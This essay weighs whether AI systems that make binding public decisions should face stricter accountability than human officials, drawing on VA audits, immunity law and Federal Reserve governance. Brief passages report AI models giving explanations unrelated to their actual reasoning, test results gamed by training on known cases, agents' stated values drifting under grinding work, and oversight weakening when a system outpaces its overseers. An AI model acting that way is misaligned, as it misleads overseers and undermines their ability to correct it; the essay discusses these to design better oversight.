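# Should AI governors be held to a stricter accountability standard than human governors?

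## What accountability means and how a standard can be stricter

An AI governor is an AI system whose decisions bind people as a public authority's do. It may handle a single task, such as deciding benefit claims, or a whole domain, such as the work of a ministry. Governments have given computers some of this work for decades. British law, for example, has let a computer decide social security claims since 1998, so long as an official is responsible for its operation. As AI systems take on harder decisions, people disagree about the terms on which they should hold such power. Some favour an asymmetry, in which AI governors face a stricter standard of accountability than human officials in the same role. Others hold the one-standard view, that both should meet the same standard. Still others think that no standard of accountability would entitle a machine to govern.

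Suppose a widow applies for a survivor's pension she is entitled to. In one case, an official skims her file, misses a medical report and turns her down. In another, an AI system misreads the death certificate and turns her down. She loses the same money either way. What can she make each of them answer for?

First, she can ask for reasons. If her husband was a US veteran, federal law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to tell her what evidence it considered, which findings went in her favour, which missing element led it to refuse the claim and how she can see the file. The duty is the same whether a person or a program decides. The lawyer Hillan Sosa told WHQR (2026), a North Carolina radio station, that a refusal is not final if its notice omits a required item, so the claimant can ask the department to decide now.

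Apart from giving reasons, the official and the program differ in how they can be held to account. A supervisor can call the official in, ask whether the official ever opened the medical report, look for the same lapse in other files and withhold a promotion. The official may not remember, or may not say. The program can't be penalized in this way, because it would not miss anything withheld from it. But if the agency has kept a copy, an engineer can run the same system on the same file, then change one fact and run it again to see what decision results.

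The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has investigated both kinds of decision-maker. The human was a senior claims official in Philadelphia. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that the official authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, some 19 times the national average for the post. The official spent 4.7 minutes on each claim, while colleagues elsewhere took about 21. Inspectors checked 32 of the official's decisions from one six-month period and found at least one error in 27. When a district director objected to the pace, the head of the Philadelphia office defended it. A manager set a cap of eight to ten authorisations an hour, but the official sometimes exceeded it.

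Since 2020, a US Department of Veterans Affairs program has granted some survivors' benefits without any human involvement. It scans the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules, authorises payment and writes the letter. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the program made about 8,100 grants in a year. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, and at least 2 percent led to improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more.

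We cannot use these figures to rank the official against the program, because the claims differed and both reports count everything from money wrongly paid to a form wrongly filled in as an "error". The program also did not commit the kind of injustice seen in the widow's case, because it cannot refuse anyone. The VA had in effect given it less power than the staff, who handle any claim it cannot grant. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, reports that the investigators found no examples of wrongful denials.

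### Actor, forum and consequences

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or, at election time, the voters. An agency that publishes all its files is transparent, but it is not accountable in this sense if no particular body has the job of examining them.

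Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the wider word "consequences" because an ombudsman who cannot punish may still get a citizen redress, and because a veto over a decision also counts. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds this old pattern in clause 61 of Magna Carta, under which four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, with the force of all twenty-five behind them.

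Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reduces Bovens's scheme to three components: transparency, answerability and sanction. Transparency is how much the forum can see of a decision and its grounds. Answerability is the duty to give the forum reasons and respond to its questions. A sanction is any consequence the forum can impose, from a penalty to correction, suspension or removal. A program can do better on one component than on another. Most of the VA program's decisions cited only the death certificate, so transparency was poor. Answerability was better, since the inspectors could question the staff who wrote the rules and get them to agree that the findings were right. On sanctions, the inspectors could recommend changes but, like most auditors, had to rely on others to enforce them.

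"Accountable" causes some confusion because it is also a word of praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality we admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call the official to account. The dispute over AI governors is about the mechanism, whereas a model constitution, the document in which an AI developer states how its model should behave, mostly concerns the virtue.

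### Blame and correction

People want accountability to give wrongdoers the blame they deserve and to improve conduct, and they tend to conflate these two aims. Kun treats improvement as the whole purpose, with reward and punishment as tools for steering an actor's future behaviour. Kun's model therefore includes a step after the sanction, in which the AI system is updated.

Correction can work with very little personal blame. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch, at a loss of about $370 million, because its software tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it. No individual was held directly responsible. Programmers, testers and managers had each handled only their own part of the work, and any of several groups might have caught the fault. According to *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020), the European Space Agency could still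 attribute the failure to the whole development organisation, and engineering practice changed significantly as a result.

Blame requires someone who can feel it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that discipline works on officials because they value their time, rank and pay, and can suffer. If the aim of accountability is deserved blame, an AI governor is therefore unsuitable, and a human has to answer for it. If the aim is correction, an AI may be easier to deal with than a human official, because one repair to a rule changes every later decision, while a reprimand changes perhaps one official. This also makes neglect more harmful, since a faulty rule keeps producing the same error until someone fixes it.

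Ordinary administration already leans more towards correction than talk of punishment suggests. For the Philadelphia official, the inspectors recommended that the department repair the faulty cases and reconsider its controls on unusually fast authorisers. For the program, they recommended repairs to the process, a better checklist for reviewers and legal advice on what the department had told Congress. They didn't recommend a penalty in either case. Blame still has a use, because a public reckoning, as Bovens points out, gives victims a hearing and can bring a bad episode to a close, and a software update does neither.

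### Which systems, and who answers for them

AI systems in government differ in how much they decide. Some only advise, as when a program scores an application and an official makes the decision. Some decide under review. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI evaluates requests for advance approval of certain treatments. According to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. Other systems make binding decisions, as the VA's program does when it grants a pension. The broadest role would be a general mandate over a field of policy, which so far exists mainly in theory, though Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

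The debate concerns AI systems whose decisions bind people, whether over one task or a whole domain. It excludes advisory systems and systems under review, provided the review is real. The VA regarded its senior officials as the last line of defence against mistakes, yet one of them was approving claims at a rate of 4.7 minutes each. If an official working at that pace were checking an AI system's refusals, the system would in effect be governing.

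The VA program is also about as simple as an AI governor could be. Staff wrote its rules, so inspectors could trace a defect to a rule. A system that learns patterns from data has no list of written rules, and Kroll notes that the rule it learns therefore does not get even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write themselves.

Who, then, appears before the forum? Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: a decision passes across so many desks that outsiders cannot tell whose it was. He describes forums that go after the organisation as a whole, or its head, or every member, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. An AI governor adds more hands. Four parties might answer for one:

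- The system can supply records and, if its designers have provided for it, reasons. It can undergo correction or removal. *Follow the Norm (2026)* warns that people are increasingly inclined to treat such systems as accountable persons, which they are not.
- The agency chose to use the system and set its task. In the VA's case it also wrote the rules and the code.
- The developer, where it is a separate company, knows most about how the system works. Kroll observes that software vendors often disclaim liability for their products.
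- The elected principal, a minister or a legislature, gave the agency its powers and answers to voters.

Schmitz and Bryson want every line of responsibility to run through human beings and end with elected representatives. If the use of a machine leaves nobody responsible, they say, somebody designed the institution that way. The British statute of 1998 took a similar approach. According to an article in Counsel, a barristers' magazine, it presumes human responsibility for the computers it permits. A forum can still set demands for the system itself. A court can require a program to give reasons, and an auditor can require it to stay within an error limit, while the agency or the developer is held responsible when it fails.

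### Four ways for a standard to be stricter

A standard can demand more disclosure. VA staff must list the evidence they considered; a stricter rule for the program might also require the department to publish the program's decision rules, log every document the program read and let outsiders test it. Agencies do not always volunteer this information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for legal limits on automated decisions, sued for WISeR's records and obtained about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. EFF believes they show widespread delays and denials of care. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages in October.

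A standard can be stricter by tolerating less error. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that in 2024, human claims processors made at least one error in about 34 percent of cases in which the VA considered reducing a veteran's disability compensation. A regulator could require a program doing that job to match that error rate, to stay below 5 percent, or never to cut a payment without due notice. The last requirement differs in kind from the first two because it prohibits one type of error and sets no limit on the others.

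A stricter standard can require a system to pass trials before it handles a real claim. Kroll says engineers treat bridges this way, establishing that the span will bear its load before anyone pours concrete. Strictly speaking, this is control rather than accountability, which for Bovens looks back on conduct. But an agency that must satisfy a forum before switching on a system still has to explain itself to someone who can refuse. Kroll cautions that advance guarantees work badly where the rules are contested or need interpretation, such as whether a person's consent was "informed", and those are the areas where AI is most attractive.

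Finally, a stricter standard can allow faster or harsher correction. In April 2020 a VA analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The service in charge closed the report the same month without changing anything. Inspectors found the defect again in decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar errors in late 2025. On 8 July 2026, VA OIG closed as implemented its recommendation for a better checklist, but its recommendation to make the decisions comply with the law is still listed as open. A harsher rule could have required shutting the program off until somebody repaired it.

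A person can accept some of these and reject others. Someone who thinks machines will soon make fewer mistakes than clerks may want full disclosure but oppose a tighter error limit, because rejecting a program that errs in 10 percent of cases when staff err in 34 percent would wrong more people. Those worried about privacy may resist disclosure, which Kun concedes can expose personal data and trade secrets, and rely on quick suspension instead. But suspension can also harm people. Most of the families the VA program paid had a valid claim, and switching it off would have sent them to the back of the queue for human staff.

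Treating humans and machines alike is also complicated. The VA applied the same law and manual to both, but its reviewers used a checklist for automated decisions that left out most of the legal requirements, so in practice the machine faced a laxer standard. When the inspectors objected, the department replied that the two checklists need not be identical. The inspectors agreed, but said they wanted equal scrutiny. Programs and clerks make different kinds of errors, so equal scrutiny may well require different tests. It will not always be obvious whether a special test for machines is a stricter standard or the same standard adapted to them.

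A stricter standard is possible if laws and engineering can make an AI governor disclose more, err less or submit to correction sooner than any human official could. Listing every document that a program has read, for example, seems quite feasible. Whether such a standard is justified depends on fairness and on how much the extra demands would burden people waiting for a decision. Even a standard that is both possible and justified may fail because nobody can enforce it. In 2022 Congress required the VA to explain how it would follow a set of principles, one of which was that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department kept granting pensions end to end and did not mention this in the plans it submitted.

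That was a simple program used by an agency with inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* argues that when a governor is more capable than its overseers, checks that require people to follow its reasoning weaken more than checks that let them intervene from outside. A parliament overseeing such a governor might keep the power to switch it off but have trouble knowing when to do so.

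## How strictly human officials are held to account

Whether a standard for AI governors is stricter depends on the standard human officials are held to now, which is hard to identify because voters, judges and employers often accept less than the law requires. The Philadelphia claims official had a legal duty to weigh the evidence in every file, yet made mistakes in most of the decisions that inspectors checked. A rule for AI systems could be far stricter than that official's practice without being stricter than the law.

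### Voters

Elections are the most familiar check on people who govern. According to the theory of retrospective voting, voters decide whether to keep an incumbent by looking back at how life went under them. Voters don't need to understand policy to do this, and a politician who expects to be judged has a reason to govern well. But voters cannot make a candidate answer questions, and their one heavy sanction is removal from office, which they can use only every few years and only on the whole record at once.

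This works only if voters can tell bad government from bad luck. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that they can. Their best-known case is the New Jersey shore, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. Resorts were three-quarters empty in high season, and President Woodrow Wilson took some of the blame. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) estimate that this reduced Wilson's vote that November by about 3 percentage points in the four shore counties, compared with the rest of the state. They also studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and found that voters punish incumbents for them most of the time. According to Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016), Achen also argues that voters tend to have a short time horizon, so a politician can make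 up for several poor years with one good one.

Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked for the same effect across all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the incumbent party's vote share by about half a point in the county where it happened, too little to distinguish from chance. When they compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 state-level election results without attacks, they still found a statistically significant "shark effect" 27 percent of the time.

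Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed sharks in general sway elections. They argue that losses affect votes only when somebody blames a politician for them, as happened in 1916 but probably not after most attacks. This explains why other attacks had no such effect, but it doesn't answer the 27 percent figure. If coastal counties often swing away from inland ones for local reasons, they may have done so in 1916 as well. The droughts are better evidence because they hurt many more people. But punishing a politician after a disaster may still be sensible. Fowler and Hall cite an argument that a disaster lets voters see how well a government prepares and responds.

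Voters can also fail by letting off the guilty, and experimenters have tested this more directly. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, pooled experiments in which researchers told people about a politician's corruption. This lowered a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, where the choice was hypothetical, but did not lower it in field experiments around real elections. Incerti does not fully trust either figure, because survey respondents give up nothing by condemning a corrupt politician, and in the field the message may have been weak or may never have reached voters.

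*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on six coordinated trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with about 24,000 observations. The researchers fixed their analysis before seeing the data. Within two months of an election, they gave voters flyers, text messages or videos about the incumbent's record, such as irregularities in municipal spending. Bad news did not measurably reduce support for the incumbent, which rose by 0.36 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. The trials could detect a shift of about five voters in a hundred, so they may have missed a smaller effect. Before the campaigns, voters' beliefs about their politicians had almost no relation to the politicians' performance (the correlation was 0.05).

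Some people who learn of corruption seem to give up on voting. *Brief 17* from the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP) describes a 2009 experiment in twelve Mexican municipalities, where such news cut turnout by 1.3 points and the incumbent party's vote by only 0.43. Outside experiments, incumbents caught in corruption tend to lose votes but often keep their seats. Politicians therefore have some reason to fear voters, but that fear is only loosely tied to what they have done.

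### Courts, immunity and who pays

A court is better equipped than an electorate to examine a single decision, because it can compel evidence, hear both sides and order a remedy. But the law shields many officials from lawsuits over their official acts. In the United States, judges, prosecutors and legislators have absolute immunity from damages for the core work of their office, whatever their motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's petition to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl.

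Most other officials, including the police, have only qualified immunity. To win damages, a victim must show that the official broke "clearly established" law, which often means finding an earlier case with similar facts. The Supreme Court has said this protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law".

The Court's main reason is that fear of lawsuits would make officials timid. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), it warned that this fear would "dampen the ardor" of all but the most resolute or the most irresponsible officials. It added that lawsuits distract officials from their work and discourage able people from taking office. These concerns are about people with careers and savings to lose, so they may not apply to an AI governor.

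In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to criminal law. Donald Trump faced federal charges over his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. The justices held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers the Constitution gives to the president alone, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Unofficial acts have no protection. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a president under threat of prosecution would hesitate to act boldly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling places presidents above the law. Congress can still impeach and remove a sitting president, but the Senate has never convicted one.

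Do lawsuits threaten officials in the way the Court supposes? Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied what happens when people sue the police for violating their constitutional rights. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), she sent records requests to the 70 largest American police agencies and 70 smaller ones, asking what they had paid in settlements and judgments from 2006 to 2011 and whether any officer had contributed. She got usable answers from 44 of the large agencies and 37 of the smaller ones, which together employ about a fifth of the country's officers.

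In the large agencies, plaintiffs won or settled about 9,225 civil rights cases and received more than $730 million. Officers contributed to the payment in 0.41 percent of these cases and supplied 0.02 percent of the money. Governments paid the rest. Courts also awarded over $3.9 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the individual, and officers paid none of it. In the smaller agencies, no officer paid anything. Governments paid even for officers they had fired or prosecuted, and some paid where law or policy forbade it. To get a smaller settlement, government lawyers sometimes threatened to leave an officer with the bill, but the government then paid it anyway.

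An officer who will almost certainly never pay has little financial reason to be timid, though publicity or time in court may still be a worry. The arrangement helps victims because a city can usually pay and an officer often can't. It does much less to improve conduct. Schwartz reports a general consensus that after governments pay, they do too little to curb misconduct or manage their officers.

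Qualified immunity also decides fewer cases than its reputation suggests. Schwartz's *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017) examined the dockets of 1,183 suits filed over two years against state and local police in five federal court districts. Defendants could have raised the immunity in 979 of them, and it led to the dismissal of 38, or 3.9 percent. Only seven of those ended before the parties had to start exchanging evidence, although sparing officials that burden is one of the Court's main aims. The doctrine may also keep some suits from being filed, because a lawyer who expects to lose on immunity may turn a client away. In *Qualified Immunity's Selection Effects* (2020), Schwartz accepts that her earlier numbers do not show whether this happens.

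Article 34 of Germany's constitution explicitly makes the state normally liable when an official breaches a duty owed to a citizen, so the citizen sues the state. The state can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The citizen must usually prove fault but does not have to find a precedent that "clearly established" the right. Germany also gives politicians less protection from criminal charges. Members of parliament are permanently protected for their votes and most of what they say in the chamber, but their immunity from prosecution for other acts ends when parliament lifts it or they lose their seat.

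### Central bankers

An AI governor would probably not stand for election, so its closest human counterparts are unelected officials with technical jobs and wide powers. Rost uses the bodies these officials run as the baseline for judging an AI in government. They are accountable through legislative oversight, judicial review and public disclosure, and delegating power to them works because a legislature can monitor what they do and take the power back. The US Federal Reserve, for example, sets interest rates, which affect the cost of a mortgage and the chance of finding a job, but voters cannot remove the people who set them.

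The Federal Reserve's governors have unusual job security. The President appoints the seven governors, with Senate confirmation, to staggered 14-year terms and may remove one only "for cause". Congress does not control the bank's budget. In return, the bank discloses a great deal. The committee that sets interest rates announces its decision and each member's vote the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. The chair testifies to Congress twice a year, where hostile members can ask about forecasts that went wrong. Committee members may have motives that do not appear in the minutes, as people often misreport their own reasons, but outsiders can check the stated reasons against what happened to prices and jobs.

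President Trump tested that job security in August 2025, when he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038. He cited an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in post while she contests the dismissal, because the President had not given her the notice and the chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority said that she was owed an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for doing so, but not a full trial.

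The majority left open whether the alleged fraud would justify removal, but it set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The argument about timid officials also applies to dismissal. If any past misstep were enough to remove a governor, the Chief Justice wrote, the governor would know it, and that knowledge would influence what the governor said and how the governor voted.

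Few other officials have this protection. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. Statutes had required a cause for these dismissals, and Fortune (2026) noted that a 91-year-old decision had also limited the power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

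The value of a right to a hearing also depends on the body that conducts the hearing. In October 2026 the White House set up a committee to investigate Cook, which her lawyers called "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). The hearing is due on 14 December. Cook's lawyer has written that she will not attend unless the administration changes the terms, as Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports.

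The central bank shows how a strong check can offset a weak one. Nobody can easily dismiss a governor for a bad decision, but anyone can see how each governor voted, and Congress can question the chair and rewrite the law that gives the bank its powers. Similarly, losing parties cannot sue a judge over a ruling, but they can usually read the reasons and ask a higher court to reverse it.

Disclosure makes up for job security only if someone reads what officials disclose and has the power to act on it. The head of the Philadelphia office, for example, knew of the claims official's pace and defended it. Disclosure also does little for someone who has already suffered irreversible harm, such as the girl in Indiana.

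### The law's demand or actual practice

Human officials must meet strict rules of conduct, but the rules for dealing with breaches are lenient. Officials must follow the law, respect people's rights and, in many posts, give reasons for their decisions. When they fail, voters may not notice, a court may find them immune, and their employer will probably pay any damages. Some of this leniency is deliberate, since courts and legislatures chose immunity and job security because they believed that frightened officials serve the public badly. Some of it is closer to neglect, as when a city breaks its own rules by paying an officer's damages and then doesn't change its training or supervision.

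Whether to compare an AI governor with what the law requires of human officials or with what they actually do depends on the purpose. An agency deciding whether to replace its staff with a program should compare the program with what the staff actually do, because that is what claimants will get if the staff stay.

But actual practice is a poor guide to the rules an AI governor should follow. The widow has a right to reasons whoever decides her claim, even if clerks sometimes ignore that right. Requiring an AI system to obey all existing law therefore holds it to the same standard as a clerk, even if few clerks meet that standard. The standards become asymmetric when lawmakers demand something of the AI system that they do not demand of a person in the same post, such as a lower error limit or immediate suspension after a serious mistake.

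A harder case is when a forum has the same rules for machines and people but enforces them fully against machines and loosely against people. A defender of the one-standard view could fairly object, but enforcing them fully against people too would resolve the objection just as well.

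## The case that constitutional design can make an AI governor more accountable

Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks an old IBM slogan that has become popular again with the spread of AI is basically wrong. The slogan, from a presentation slide, was that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. But a computer's owner may record everything it does, open it up to find a fault, rewrite the faulty part or scrap the machine, and nobody will call this cruel. It would be monstrous for an employer to do the same to staff, operating on the brain of anyone who kept giving wrong answers. A computer can't feel social punishment, but Masley sees punishment as only a clumsy way of getting better behaviour, and one that often fails on people too.

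One of Masley's examples is a Waymo robotaxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymos do over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone can read the number plate. A driverless car films its surroundings and carries its company's brand, so the cat's owner knows whom to blame. The company has a strong reason to fix the fault because bad publicity costs it money.

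That example depends on publicity as much as on technology. If a company finds a fault in its system and quietly patches it, the company has controlled the system, but nobody has held anyone to account in Bovens's sense, because no forum asked for an explanation or passed judgement. Being able to watch and rewrite a machine makes it more accountable only if someone other than its owner can do so.

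The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, wants the law to make sure that AI can be held to account. She rejects the criticism that AI is too complex for this. Societies, she argues, have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, although the brains of the people who run them are far harder to inspect than anything engineers build. She wrote that after every death involving a driverless car up to then, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted this and why it acted as it did.

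Bryson would give other software developers duties similar to those of carmakers, who are heavily regulated. Developers would have to log their code and data, document their tests and monitor the system in use, and they would pay for any damage unless they proved they had taken this care. Humans would always be accountable for the system. Bryson warns that an AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", because it would take the blame but could not suffer for it.

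Constitutional design sets the powers, limits, checks and removal procedures for whoever governs. Together, Masley's and Bryson's points imply that it could make an AI governor more accountable than any person, even if the AI feels nothing and deserves no blame. A constitution could give a court or an auditor a complete record of the AI's conduct, unlimited opportunities to test it, and the power to alter or stop it at once. No decent society would give anyone such power over a human official.

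### Decision logs and replay

Suppose an AI system refused a widow's pension claim after misreading her husband's death certificate. The certificate lists cardiac arrest as the immediate cause of death and, on the next line, an underlying disease that the law connects with his military service, but the system read only the first line.

A complete decision log would store every document the system received, what the system extracted from each, the model's exact version and settings, any database consulted, and the decision. The agency's computers would write it, but an auditor should hold a copy so that the agency cannot alter the record after a complaint. Anyone who compared the log with the certificate would find the missing line in minutes.

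A log is less reliable as a record of why an AI acted. An AI model can explain a refusal fluently, but the explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the refusal. A reader commenting on Masley's essay objects that a driver's account of an accident, even if partly reconstructed, draws on thinking that took place, whereas an AI might only generate a plausible story. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, cite research by the AI company Anthropic which found that reasoning models "don't always say what they think". People misreport their reasons too, so a forum should check any stated reason.

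An engineer can check it by loading the stored model and running the widow's original file again, unchanged. The system should refuse her again. If it doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the decision depended partly on chance. The engineer then adds the missing disease and changes nothing else. If the system now grants the pension, the misreading made the difference. If it still refuses, the fault lies elsewhere, regardless of the reason given in the refusal letter.

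The auditor can then ask how many other families the same fault has hurt. Suppose the auditor replays 10,000 past claims (the figures here are invented). The unchanged run reproduces 9,994 of the decisions, which leaves six to explain. Staff then read the death certificates by eye, and the auditor reruns the claims with the causes of death corrected. This turns 118 refusals into grants and 12 grants into refusals. The agency can now identify 118 families who probably lost money in the way the widow did, most of whom may never have complained, and 12 it may have paid by mistake. The auditor also reruns the claims with only the claimants' surnames changed. If 40 decisions change, the system is responding to surnames, which should make no difference.

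An inspector could learn much less from a human official's file, which would contain the application, the certificate, the letter and perhaps a checklist and some time stamps. The inspector could see that the official got the cause of death wrong, but not whether the official skipped the second line, misunderstood it or would have refused the claim anyway, because nobody can make the official repeat the decision under the same conditions with one fact changed. The inspectors in the Philadelphia case checked 32 decisions. Redoing 10,000 claims at the 21 minutes each that that official's colleagues spent would take 3,500 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, and the official would know that inspectors were watching.

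Replay shows what the system does with a file, but someone who knows the law still has to judge whether the result is right. It cannot reveal evidence that never reached the file or identify the widows who gave up halfway through the form. It also covers only a small fraction of possible cases. A file with just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible versions, so an auditor who changes one fact at a time will miss faults that appear only when two or three facts occur together.

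Discrimination is especially hard to detect this way. An auditor might change the claimant's race in every file and see no effect, because the system was using postcodes that correlate closely with race. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, since bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code.

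Replay also becomes less useful as the governor's job gets broader. An auditor could give an AI central bank last year's figures with lower inflation and see whether it chose a different interest rate. But the auditor could not rerun the economy to learn what that rate would have done. Replay works much better for an agency that decides thousands of separate claims than for a ministry that makes a few large decisions, each of which changes the conditions for the next.

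### Trials and proofs

A forum can also demand evidence before it grants any power. A benefits system might first decide thousands of old claims, then work alongside human staff for some months without its decisions taking effect. An independent examiner should choose the test cases and keep them secret, because a developer who had them could train the system to pass.

Such a trial can set a standard that no human candidate could be tested against. If the examiner draws 300 claims at random and finds no wrongful refusals, the true rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, ruling out an error rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* cases without an error, so ruling out a rate of one wrongful refusal in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. A program could work through that many quickly, but a government appointing a judge has to rely on interviews, references and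 a record of past work.

A good result may not last, however. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution, describes having an AI system recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. It matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily flip its recommendation. In other work, Hall and his colleagues gave AI agents repetitive, grinding tasks and found that the agents more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Hall does not think they were conscious or rebelling, but he worries that an agent's stated values can shift as it works. An examiner would therefore need to reword the test cases and repeat the trial after the system had been in the job for a while.

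Even after a successful trial, publishing the source code would not show the widow whether the agency decided her claim using the approved system, some other program or an official's whim. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its code. If a system learns from data, the code shows how it learns but not the rule it learned. Full disclosure can also expose private files or show tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

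Kroll and colleagues aim for what they call procedural regularity, which means deciding every case under an announced set of rules, consistently applied. They show how cryptography can prove this while the rule stays secret. For a benefits agency, it could work like this:

1. Before deciding any claims, the agency combines its rule *f* with a secret random number *r* to produce a short code *c*, and publishes *c*. For a learned system, *f* is the full set of numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can in practice work out *f* from *c*, and the agency cannot find a different rule that fits the same *c*.
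2. When a claim arrives, the agency commits to the file *x* in the same way, and the system produces a decision, *y* = *f*(*x*).
3. The agency sends the claimant *y* with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that *y* comes from applying the committed rule to the committed file, and it reveals nothing more about either.
4. The claimant's lawyer runs a program that checks the proof against *c*. A court that wants to see the rule itself can order the agency to hand over *f* and *r*, then recompute *c* to confirm that the agency hasn't substituted another rule.

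Here a machine can meet a standard that a person cannot. An official can publish guidelines and sincerely intend to follow them, but cannot prove that the guidelines produced a particular decision. The commitment also creates a public record of every update, because a changed model needs a new code.

The proof would not have helped the widow, though. It would be valid, because the agency did apply its committed rule to her file, but that rule misreads death certificates. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. Proving a decision by a large model also takes far more computing than making the decision, so an agency might prove only a sample, or let an auditor with a copy of the model rerun cases instead.

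*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short version of the argument on a legal blog, suggests that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever the input. An invariant might be that no refusal takes effect until the claimant has a notice listing the evidence. Engineers can sometimes prove such a property for every possible case, which testing cannot do. They could rarely prove much about a large learned model, but they could put a small conventional program around it that blocks any refusal without a proper notice.

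### Mandates, divided powers and suspension

Logs and proofs supply evidence, but a constitution must also give someone the power to act on it. One way is to make the governor's power expire unless someone renews it. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes small community AI systems called Kami, an idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford University. In Stanger's example, a county historical society has a Kami that answers questions about local records. Its charter caps its computing power and lasts three years, after which the Kami retires unless the society's board votes to keep it.

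A Kami that answers questions about old farms makes no binding decisions, but a legislature could set similar limits on a benefits system that does. It could restrict the system to one kind of pension and a fixed number of claims, and have its authority expire on a set date. Opponents would not have to prove misconduct to end it. Short terms are riskier with human officials, because a judge who needs reappointment every year may rule to please whoever decides on it. A program has no career to protect, but its vendor might tune it to please the agency and keep the contract.

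Renewal can become a formality once nobody else can do the work. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives an example in *Beyond Individual Accountability*. After Kentucky withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting fraud, social workers still lacked the skills they had lost, and their work remained automated.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons would also move oversight of the state's AI systems from the government of the day to a body separate from the executive, like the "control" power proposed by the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen. Citizens could look up which systems exist and what they are for in public registers, like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam. Citizens' assemblies would give the public a say in whether to use AI in a given field at all.

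In the widow's case, one system might decide claims while a second, from a different developer, checks its denials. An auditor would keep the logs and stored models, and a tribunal could order payment. Designers might also add a "law-following AI", an agent built to refuse unlawful actions even when its operator orders them. Software makes some of this separation easier because a checking program, unlike the head of the Philadelphia office, has no colleague to protect.

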